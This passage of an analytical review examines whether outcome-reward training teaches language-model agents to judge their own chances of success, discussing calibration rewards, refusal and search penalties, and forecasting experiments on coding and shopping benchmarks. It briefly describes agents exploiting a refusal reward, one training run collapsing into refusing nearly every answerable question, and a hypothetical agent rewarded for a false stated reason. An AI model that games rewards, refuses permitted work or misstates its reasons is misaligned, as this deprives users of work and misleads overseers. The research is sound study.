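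A more general objection to the incidental-training view comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*. They argue that training of this kind is blind to what the agent expected. A confident success gets the same reinforcement as a lucky one, and a failure that the agent saw coming gets the same penalty as one that surprised it. In their notation, the gradient, which is the direction in which an update moves the model's weights, satisfies

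average gradient given the belief and the result = average gradient given the result alone

If this were true of every belief, outcome reward could not teach an agent to judge its chances, except by accident.

Whether the objection holds depends on where the belief appears. After the model answers a question, but before it sees the result, Zhang and colleagues show it the question and its answer in a separate prompt and ask whether the answer is correct, with "unsure" as a third option. The reply isn't part of the attempt, so GRPO never assigns it an advantage. Two identical attempts with the same reward produce the same update, even if the model trusted one and doubted the other. The objection is therefore essentially right for beliefs of this kind. The equation is slightly too strong, though, because the attempts a model doubts may differ in content from those it trusts. If the login agent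 tends to doubt its long patches, the failures it expected will discourage long patches more than the failures it didn't expect.

The update does depend on the agent's belief when the agent writes that belief into its reasoning and acts on it. After 30 calls, the login agent had a 50% chance of success if it switched to reverting the library and a 37% chance if it tried the repair first. Suppose that in half of a large group of attempts the agent writes that it cannot make the repair and switches, and in the other half it writes that the repair is nearly done and continues. The attempts with the doubtful sentence get an average advantage of about +0.13 and the others about −0.13, so training makes the doubtful sentence more likely and the hopeful one less likely.

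The doubtful sentence is rewarded only because of the switch that follows it. If the agent had instead written, falsely, that the repair had broken the payment system, and had switched for that reason, that sentence would have received the same +0.13. So outcome reward can affect beliefs that guide choices, but, as with the inflated estimates earlier, it doesn't necessarily favour accurate ones. The objection therefore doesn't refute the incidental-training view, though it means a developer shouldn't expect outcome reward to correct a belief that the agent reports only when asked.

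Such a belief could still improve as a side effect, since the network that writes the answers also gives the estimate.

### Testing the fall in overconfident failures

Zhang and colleagues' baseline seems to show this side effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on multiple-choice chemistry questions using self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. This differs from outcome-only reinforcement learning, but both ignore the model's stated beliefs. The overconfident-failure rate, the share of wrong answers among those the model had predicted would be right, fell from 75.3% at the start of training to 34.2% at the end.

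The constant-estimate trap applies here too. A model that always predicts success has an overconfident-failure rate equal to its overall failure rate. Zhang and colleagues don't report the baseline's success rates during training, but in five other runs with the same model and questions, success rose from about 25% to about 70%. At those rates, the overconfident-failure rate of a model that always answered "correct" would fall from about 75% to about 30%, a drop of about 45 points. The baseline's rate fell by 41 points. The baseline did better than a constant answer at the end of training only if its final success rate was below 65.8%. That is possible, since its accuracy on validation questions averaged 63.0% over training and peaked at 73.4%, but its overconfident-failure rate could have fallen this much without the model learning anything about its chances of success.

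A second set of problems, on choosing and calling software tools, showed a similar pattern, with the baseline's rate falling from 77.7% to 40.7%. Its validation accuracy averaged 57.7% and never went above 60.2%, so always predicting success would have been wrong about 40% to 42% of the time. The comparison is approximate because the validation problems were not the training problems, but it suggests that self-assessment improved little.

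The other five runs used the paper's proposed method, which does take the model's beliefs into account. It multiplies the update from an attempt by 1 + α whenever the belief and the result disagree. Unlike methods that score confidence directly, it leaves the reward unchanged. The table compares these runs with the results of always predicting success.

| α | Success rate, start → end | Overconfident-failure rate, start → end | Same rate for a constant "correct", start → end |
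|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.8% → 71.4% | 74.1% → 25.3% | 75.2% → 28.6% |
| 0.25 | 25.6% → 71.2% | 73.9% → 25.0% | 74.4% → 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.9% → 73.2% | 76.8% → 20.9% | 77.1% → 26.8% |
| 1 | 26.0% → 67.5% | 73.2% → 23.9% | 74.0% → 32.5% |
| 2 | 24.9% → 71.7% | 74.4% → 24.9% | 75.1% → 28.3% |

Before training, the models' predictions of their own success were hardly more informative than a constant answer, with error rates less than 1.2 points apart. After training, their predictions were 3 to 9 points better than a constant answer, so the models had learned to recognize some of their wrong answers. But most of the roughly 50-point fall in their error rate came from succeeding more often.

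It is also unclear how much the beliefs contributed to this improvement. With α at 0.1, the method made the average update only 7% larger at the start and 2% larger at the end, yet the final overconfident-failure rate was 9 points lower than the baseline's. A control that gave extra weight to every wrong answer, regardless of beliefs, had a rate of 25.0%, close to that of most runs in the table.

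Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with conversations of up to 48 turns, in which a simulated student or teacher asks for help with school mathematics and complains if the reply sounds machine-written. Training scored every turn, not only the final result. For the agent trained with GRPO alone, beliefs matched results 83.5% of the time, averaged over the run. There is no figure from before training, so this average can't show what training changed.

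One run in this test had the same problem in the opposite direction. With α at 2, the agent trained with GRPO had the lowest overconfident-failure rate of the GRPO runs, 2.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that it got there by predicting failure almost every time, which left few tasks where it could fail after predicting success.

### Progress estimates in an online shop

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a long-horizon agentic task. It used WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that fits a description. Before each action, the agent had to estimate what percentage of the task it had completed. The baseline agents trained with a GRPO variant that rewarded the outcome of the purchase and didn't score the estimates.

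These estimates were part of the attempt, so they received the same advantage as the reasoning and the actions. The study therefore partly tests the case that Zhang and colleagues' argument leaves open. If outcome reward improves the beliefs that an agent writes down before it acts, the estimates should end up lower in attempts that are going wrong.

The estimates hardly differed between successful and failed attempts. The table gives the average gap over all steps. The untrained models had the same kind of instruction to assess their progress.

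| Model size | Success rate, untrained → trained | Gap in estimates after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.2% → 67.2% | 1.9 points |
| 3 billion | 16.4% → 68.2% | 1.1 points |
| 7 billion | 10.9% → 74.7% | 0.0 points |

The smallest agent's estimates rose in nearly a straight line, in failures as well as successes, as they would if it simply added a fixed amount each turn. The largest agent's estimates almost never changed from one step to the next. All three agents had become much better at shopping without learning to report when a purchase was going badly.

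This is the most relevant evidence in the four papers against the idea that outcome reward on multi-step tasks teaches agents to assess themselves, but it is limited. Ma and colleagues give no estimates from before outcome training, so the study can't show whether or how training changed them. Progress can also differ from the chance of success. An agent that has found the right shoes but chosen the wrong colour may be most of the way through the task, but it will still fail. And because the agents couldn't decline a purchase and lost nothing by failing, they may have had little use for the estimates.

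In RePro, Ma and colleagues' own method, the agent reviews each finished attempt and estimates its progress again at every step. Training then rewards the agent when its estimates during the attempt agree with these later ones. The later estimates differ much more between successes and failures, by 6, 32 and 19 points for the three model sizes. But the agent makes them after learning the result, and it is told that the last step of a successful attempt should be near 100%. They show that an agent can describe a failure in hindsight, but they aren't evidence that it could have predicted the failure.

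A small preliminary experiment suggests that asking for progress estimates doesn't make them useful either. Ma and colleagues had two larger models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-5.1, assess their progress before each action, without further training. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 42.8% to 36.3%. When the models first saw examples of successful attempts with progress marked in hindsight, the rates were 59.6% and 47.3%. When the examples instead had random percentages and invented reasons, the rates were 57.8% and 45.3%, so accurate markings added only about 2 points. Each figure comes from two runs on the same 256 tasks.

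An earlier abstract of the paper reportedly claimed that awareness of progress cannot emerge from outcome reward. The later version concludes only that it "does not reliably emerge from prompting or outcome-oriented training". The evidence fits the weaker claim, because the failure of a few small models to develop this awareness in a 15-step shopping task doesn't show that no agent could, particularly when the task provided so little incentive to develop it.

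None of these four papers measures the same agent's success estimates before and after outcome-only training on long, multi-turn tasks. WebShop would be an easy place to start. The untrained and trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter agent could each estimate their chance of completing the same purchases, both before starting and halfway through. Researchers could then score each version's estimates against both versions' results. The untrained agent completes about one purchase in nine, so a test with 1,000 purchases would include more than 100 of its successes.

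## Adding a cost for failure or a reward for declining

The WebShop agents' progress estimates were uninformative and probably had little effect on reward, which fits the idea that agents learn to assess themselves in training only where doing so earns reward. Other experiments test this idea by changing what earns reward. The least direct approach adds unanswerable questions to the training data and leaves the agent to work out when to decline. Other approaches reward the agent for declining or penalize it for each search, so the decision itself affects reward. The most direct approach scores the agent's stated confidence.

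### Unanswerable questions in the training data

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that require several facts, with up to 20 turns per question. The agent could reply "not enough information" instead of answering. As is usual with outcome rewards, refusing an answerable question earned nothing. The team then mixed unanswerable questions into the training data and tested the agents on three benchmarks of answerable questions. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a version first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

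| Unanswerable share of training questions | Refused, original model | Accuracy, original model | Refused, after imitation | Accuracy, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

The same data made one agent refuse half of the test questions and had almost no effect on the other. This is likely because the second agent had practised only successful searches and so almost never tried refusing. GRPO can't reinforce a response that never appears in the group of sampled responses.

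An agent that knew its limits would have refused mainly the questions it was going to get wrong, but the first agent's refusals were only slightly selective. Its accuracy fell by 16.7 points while its refusal rate rose by 51.7 points. If training didn't otherwise change how well it answered, it would have got about 32% of the newly refused questions right, compared with 47% if it had refused at random.

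This isn't surprising, because unanswerable questions train an agent to judge task feasibility, not its own limits.

### A fixed reward for declining

A fixed reward for refusing makes the right choice depend on the agent's chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.05, the agent should answer whenever that chance is above 5%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues' agent could reach about 49% accuracy without a reward for refusing, so it should have answered most questions. But when they trained the original model with a reward of 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right.

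GRPO's reward scaling probably contributed to this collapse. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a question fail and the other is a refusal. The refusal gets an advantage of about +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An agent that is still bad at searching produces many groups like this, and each one strongly reinforces refusing. Once every attempt is a refusal, the agent gets no signal to start answering again. *UCPO* also identifies biased advantages as a problem in training with rewards for expressing uncertainty, and proposes normalizing certain and uncertain responses separately.

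The agents that started from imitation training didn't collapse. The table includes their results with fixed rewards and with the team's adaptive reward.

| Reward for refusing | Refused | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |
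| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.25 | 22.5% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.5 | 30.6% | 48.4% | 69.9% |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 38.3% | 45.8% | 73.8% |

By the same calculation, with a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing, the agent would have got about 28% of the newly refused questions right, compared with 55% if it had refused at random. This is some of the better evidence for the incidental-training view. The reward was the same for every question, so it contained no information about what the agent could answer, yet the agent learned to refuse mostly questions it would have got wrong.

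But the agent's choices were far from optimal. When each refusal earned 0.8 points, its mix of answers and refusals averaged about 0.78 points per question, less than it would have earned by refusing every question.

### A reward based on the agent's own success rate

The adaptive reward uses a measurement of the agent's ability. Before this stage of training, the team measured how often a version of the agent that never refused answered each training question correctly. If that rate is p, the basic reward for refusing is

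1 − p^γ

where the team raises any p below 0.05 to 0.05. They call γ the "courage" factor, and a lower value makes refusing less attractive. At γ = 1, an agent with a 50% chance of being right earns the same on average from answering and refusing. At γ = 0.2, it breaks even at about 25%.

A second part of the reward depends on how often the agent refuses across a batch of questions. The target rate is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch. The reward for refusing falls, possibly as far as −1, if the agent refuses more often than that, and rises if it refuses less often. This part trains a refusal rate by design, and the rates settled within 20 to 30 training steps at levels that depended on γ.

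The adaptive reward prevented the collapse. The agent trained from the original model with γ = 0.2 refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right. But the team didn't test the two parts separately, so the batch target alone might have been enough to stop the agent from refusing everything.

Among agents that started from imitation training, the adaptive reward had only a small advantage over a fixed one when refusal rates were similar. The agent with a fixed reward of 0.2 refused 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right, while the adaptive agent with γ = 0.25 refused 22.5% and got 50.9% right. The agent with a fixed reward of 0.4 was almost as accurate as one would expect an adaptive agent to be at a similar refusal rate. The best adaptive agent, with γ = 0.2, did well partly because it refused less often.

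The results for each benchmark help show whether the agents learned their own limits. The accuracy columns are for agents trained without a reward for refusing, and the refusal columns are for adaptive agents with γ = 0.2.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original model | Refused, original model | Accuracy, after imitation | Refused, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.9% | 38.7% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
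| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.3% | 16.3% | 59.1% | 34.1% |
| HotpotQA | 63.6% | 18.7% | 67.4% | 9.7% |

The agent trained from the original model refused most often on the benchmark where it was weakest. After imitation training, however, the agent refused two and a half times as often on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on MuSiQue, even though it was 20 points more accurate on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It gave wrong answers to 47% of all questions on MuSiQue, compared with 15% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. An agent with a good sense of its overall chances would have refused more often on MuSiQue. This agent may have learned to notice when a search had clearly found nothing, which wouldn't help on questions where it found a plausible but wrong answer.

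An example from the study fits this explanation. The agent was asked how many miles of highway there are in the city where a Chinese emperor greeted a certain guest. It identified the city as Nanjing, found an article that gave the city's highway density but not the total length, and refused to answer. A careful reader of that article might also have refused.

So the developer's choice of γ largely determined how often the agent refused, while the agent learned something about which questions to refuse. It could still have learned only to respond to cues in the questions and search results. Basing the reward on the agent's own success rate doesn't rule this out, because a question's general difficulty predicts that rate fairly well. A useful control would train the same agent with another model's success rates in the formula. If the agent refused just as well, using its own success rates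 would have added nothing.

A related method, *BAPO* (2026), rewards "I don't know" only if none of the agent's attempts at the question in that group succeeded. It also switches this reward off at times during training to stop the agent from exploiting it.

### A price on searches

Penalizing searches tests a different judgment, whether the agent can already answer the question. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to make that judgment. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent on outcome reward alone and found that by step 50 almost every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the agent had enough evidence rose to about 50%. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) also reports that tool calls rose steadily during training.

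In principle, a fixed penalty for each search would be enough to make an agent search selectively. If the agent loses 0.1 points per search and earns 1 for a correct answer, it should search only when that raises its chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the agent trained on outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250. The best policy under this reward required self-assessment, but the agent learned a cruder one, as also happened with the fixed reward for refusing.

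During training, their own method measures what the agent knows. For each question, the agent makes one group of attempts with search and another without. If at least two attempts succeed without search, the method penalizes every search on that question. If attempts succeed only with search, it penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. The penalty applies only to attempts with fully correct answers, so the agent can't gain by searching less and answering wrongly. The team adds the penalty only after ordinary outcome training has stopped improving the agent.

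The table gives average results over seven benchmarks for agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model. Search-R1 is an earlier agent trained with outcome reward, and the imitation agent learned from sampled attempts that succeeded.

| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question | Unnecessary searching | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 45.7% | 1.56 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
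| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

The agent trained with SAAS searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 82.8% to 100% for the three earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning. The imitation agent's rate was 52.5%, so much of the difference comes from outcome training having made the earlier agents search almost every time.

The SAAS agent was also selective, at least on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It searched on 29.4% of the questions it could answer from memory and averaged 0.56 searches per question overall. If it could answer 55.7% of the questions from memory, as the original model could, and never searched more than once on any of those, then it averaged about 0.9 searches on each of the others.

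Tang and colleagues also had to repeat the measurement during training, because the share of questions that the agent could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When they measured this only once, before training a 3-billion-parameter model, and kept the same labels throughout, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%, though the number of searches barely changed. This shows that up-to-date information about an agent's ability is useful in training it. But the training system measured that ability, and the agent might have learned only which kinds of question to search for.

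*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. Multiplying the reward by 0.9 whenever an agent used a tool produced a "tool-shy" agent that searched too little on questions that required searching. A reward matched to the model's own knowledge reduced searching from 80.5% to 74.7% on an easier benchmark and raised it from 71.4% to 94.0% on a harder one. This adjustment is sensible, but an agent could make it by recognizing the kind of question rather than by judging its own knowledge.

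The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes IKEA, a method that favours correct answers reached with fewer searches and trains the model on a balanced mix of questions it can and can't answer from memory.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers can also score the agent's estimate directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer followed by its confidence in it, and trained the model with a method they call RLCR. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

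z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose that a given answer is correct with probability p. The average reward is then

p[1 − (c − 1)²] + (1 − p)[0 − c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model maximizes its average reward by stating its true probability of being correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.27. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², which rises with the chance of being right, so the model can't gain by deliberately choosing a bad answer and reporting low confidence in it.

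That second property depends on the scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, a model would earn 0 for a wrong answer that it rated at 0%, but about −0.19 on average for answers that it correctly rated at 50%.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, which covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error here counts both underconfidence and overconfidence.

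| Training | AUROC, same task | Calibration error, same task | AUROC, six others | Calibration error, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Outcome reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model was about as accurate with the confidence reward as with the outcome reward, scoring 62.1% compared with 63.0% on the training task and 56.2% compared with 53.9% on the other datasets. The transfer is important because the model could have judged its chances on the training task by checking whether a paragraph was missing, which wouldn't work on trivia questions that come without paragraphs. It must have learned something more general, although its AUROC of 0.68 could still come from a sense of which questions are hard for language models. It also gave its confidence only after answering.

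Even this reward doesn't always improve discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's success rates on two benchmarks differed by 39.1%, but its average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's habits before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, including those with wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can reward a low estimate only after the model has produced one, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. When they first taught the model to use the whole range by imitating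 responses with suitable confidence values, both calibration and discrimination improved under five different confidence rewards. The agents that never tried refusing had the same problem, because an incentive to decline or express doubt has no effect if the model never does so in training.

Other methods train forecasts made before an attempt. In *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent coding tasks and predict how many of its attempts at each would succeed. The model's reward was 1 minus the absolute error in its predicted success rate. They report that its predictions were poor before training. In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used an agent's own mistakes on household tasks as labels to teach it when to ask for help.

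### Whether long tasks already carry such costs

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that a reward for correctness doesn't produce calibration, so developers have to train for it deliberately. The evidence supports them for stated confidence. Outcome reward left Damani and colleagues' model unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a small change to the reward corrected much of this.

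A defender of the incidental-training view can reply that these experiments left out the incentives that make self-assessment useful. Damani himself says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that standard training gives a model no reason to express uncertainty. Real long tasks have limits on time, money and tool calls. Developers who impose such limits to save money aren't aiming at self-knowledge, so any self-knowledge that resulted would still be incidental.

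However, a limit affects training only if it forces the agent to choose. Zhang, Fan and colleagues' search agent had a limit of 20 turns but almost never refused under ordinary outcome reward. Tang and colleagues' agents averaged one or two searches per question, so a 20-turn limit would rarely have affected them. The login agent's limit of 70 calls gives it a reason to choose well between routes, but no reason to decline the job.

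Training on long tasks can even reward extra effort. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents for long searches and adds a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward for each tool call, up to 30 calls, as long as the answer earns some credit. Ignoring any other penalties, a correct answer after 30 calls earns about 10% more than the same answer after ten. The bonus encourages agents to try several wordings of a query, but it also gives less reward to an agent that recognizes early that it has enough evidence and stops.

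A shared budget would be a more natural way to make declining worthwhile. If the login agent had 700 calls for 20 repairs, instead of 70 for each, abandoning a hopeless repair would leave more calls for the others. The agent would then earn more reward by choosing its repairs well, even with no reward for declining.

The results with flat costs suggest that such training might teach a weak agent to abandon almost everything, as the search agent did when refusing earned 0.05. An agent that was already fairly competent and sometimes gave up might instead learn to abandon mainly the repairs it would have failed, as the agents with fixed rewards did after imitation training. The reply is more plausible for choices about which tasks to attempt than for calibrated confidence, because a shared budget rewards good choices even when the agent's stated chances of success are wrong. Giving the agent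 a hidden deficit could then show whether those choices depended on its own ability.

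## Measuring self-assessment in deployed agents on long tasks

The training experiments mostly used small open models on short or narrow tasks. Commercial agents are far more capable, and their developers have probably trained them on many more long tasks, so any self-knowledge this training produces should be easier to find in them. Researchers have looked for it by asking these agents to predict their own success and by giving them tasks they should decline.

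### Forecasts made before starting

Barkan and colleagues first tested single-step coding on the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt, then tried to solve it in a separate conversation. The team tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families with any reasoning switched off. A model that could reason before answering might have solved the task first and then reported its confidence in a finished answer.

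All the models overestimated how many tasks they would solve, though most were better than chance at giving higher confidence to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, tended to be higher too. But the Claude models started from a low level, and most still scored below several Llama and GPT models on this measure.

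The Claude trend could have arisen without any gain in self-knowledge. An agent's overconfidence can fall and its AUROC can rise just because it succeeds more often, as in the earlier example of fixed estimates for easy, medium and hard tasks. All the models attempted the same 1,140 tasks, so researchers could check this without a new experiment by scoring each Claude model's estimates against the other Claude models' results as well as its own.

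Kaddour and colleagues used much longer tasks. They sampled 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. Agents built on three commercial models attempted the tasks. Separate agents built on the same model gave the estimates, one after reading the task and exploring the code without being able to run or change it, and another after seeing the finished patch.

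| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | AUROC | Estimate for the finished patch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the AUROC values are uncertain. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals for estimates made before the attempt are 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates of the finished patch did, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

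The agents' estimates before the attempt were less accurate than always stating the model's overall success rate. That constant estimate would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models in the table, while the agents' estimates scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34. Gemini's estimates were especially uninformative because it gave almost every task a 99% chance of success, so they barely distinguished one task from another.

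The three models also made very similar forecasts. Before the attempt, all three predicted the same result on 87% of the tasks, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. They were right on only 13% of those tasks. Most of these agreements must have been predictions of success on tasks where at least one model failed, as we would expect if the models were generally optimistic.

### Whether failures make agents more selective

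In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python task. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 if it succeeded at an accepted task and lost $1 if it failed, and it saw the result before the next offer. The model could solve half of the tasks on average, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, the same as declining every contract. A model that forecast its results perfectly would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

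GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout and roughly broke even, though its discrimination improved slightly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not.

A higher cutoff can do this by letting a model use information its estimates already contain. In the earlier example of ten repair jobs, the agent that gave estimates of 90% and 60% took every job and ended with zero points. With a cutoff of 80%, it would have taken only the first five and ended with 3 points, although its AUROC would have been the same.

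Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident. After they failed half of their recent tasks, their estimated chance of success on the next contract still averaged above 50%.

The experiment's design allows simpler explanations for Sonnet's caution than a growing knowledge of its own limits. The instructions told models that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more judicious afterwards, so a model could become more selective by following them. The 512 series also covered every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks exactly once, so the next task was as likely to be solvable after three failures as after three successes. A model could therefore learn only that it had been too optimistic in general.

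The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The experiment used 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed, with small changes for two models released later. A model that knew only which Python tasks are hard for language models could therefore have made perfect choices. The experiment left out the other 676 tasks, 59% of the benchmark, on which the models' results differed. These are the tasks on which a model would have gained most from knowing its own strengths.

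The experiment does show that stated estimates and choices went together. Each model's decisions almost always fit a cutoff, which could depend on how much money it had at the time. From these cutoffs, Barkan and colleagues worked out how much each model valued different amounts of money. If a model with balance w is indifferent about a contract at an estimated chance p, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

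where u is the value it puts on a balance. For instance, a model that starts with nothing and accepts only above 70% behaves as if losing $1 were about 2.3 times as bad as gaining $1 is good.

By this measure, every model was averse to risk and made roughly rational choices given its estimates. However, a high cutoff can also compensate for inflated estimates, as it did for the version of the login agent that overstated every chance by 25 points. We therefore can't tell from the cutoffs alone whether a model was being cautious about money or correcting for its optimism. The models also had to write the estimate just before the decision, on the same line, which would encourage them to make the two consistent.

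### Estimates while the work is under way

The third experiment, in which the agent made an estimate after every tool call, is the most similar to the login repair. Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified to fix within the 70-call budget. After submitting a fix, the agent also estimated the chance that it was correct.

Most agents' estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each fault, although the team had expected them to. Of the ten models and settings tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident during the work, and it was the weakest at the tasks. Only four had significantly better discrimination at the end than after the first call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on repairs they would complete, which at first improved discrimination. But their confidence also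 rose slowly on repairs they would fail, and discrimination eventually fell below its starting level.

Barkan and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting, did no better than other models in overconfidence or discrimination, and sometimes did worse. They had expected reasoning models to do better because they thought training in reasoning would encourage calibrated confidence and changes of course, which is close to the incidental-training view.

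This result is only weak evidence against the view. GPT-5.1 appears on both sides of the comparison, once with its reasoning switched off and once at medium effort. Switching reasoning off changes what the model does during the task but doesn't undo its training, so comparing these two settings gives no evidence about what training taught. The other comparisons involve models that differ in many ways besides their training in reasoning.

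Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. They cut off the record of each attempt at three points and had a separate agent estimate the chance of success from the work up to that point.

| Model | Estimate at 25% of the attempt | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at the three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
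| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Claude's estimates fell by 41 points between the first and last checkpoints, whereas Barkan's Claude agents became more confident. One likely reason is that Barkan's agents rated work they had chosen to do and were still doing, while Kaddour's judging agent read another agent's unfinished work. The judging agent was also prompted to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, and it could find plenty to criticize in a long record of searches and failed tests.

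An unfinished repair may also look like a failing one. When another Claude agent saw the finished patches, the average estimate rose from 17% back to 61%, although the success rate was the same 27%. Kaddour's checkpoints always came before the end of an attempt. Barkan and colleagues counted tool calls instead, and when an agent submitted early, they carried its last estimate forward to call 70. Their later averages therefore include more and more finished repairs, which would raise the average if agents are more confident in finished work.

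The studies also used different models and tasks. One tested Sonnet models on SWE-bench Verified, and the other tested Opus 4.5 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would have the working agent and a separate reader give estimates at the same points in the same attempts.

Neither trend helped much in predicting results. Kaddour and colleagues call the falling confidence "cold feet" because average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within about 5 points. Claude's estimates even fell further on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Halfway through, Claude was overconfident by only 10 points, its smallest gap so far, but its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its estimates were more realistic overall but had lost most of their information about which repairs would work.

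### Reviewing a finished patch

An agent reviewing a plausible patch can miss a problem that an agent noticed before the patch existed. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the work required an exact name from inside the browser engine that it might not know without looking it up. The agent that reviewed the patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The first estimate is a rare case of an agent lowering its forecast because of a gap in its own knowledge, though any other model might have had the same gap.

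Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex made the flat cut described earlier, lowering its estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on those that didn't. The drops were 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and 8 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5, so looking for bugs may have helped these two agents identify faulty patches. With so few working patches, the gap between the two drops was not statistically significant for either agent.

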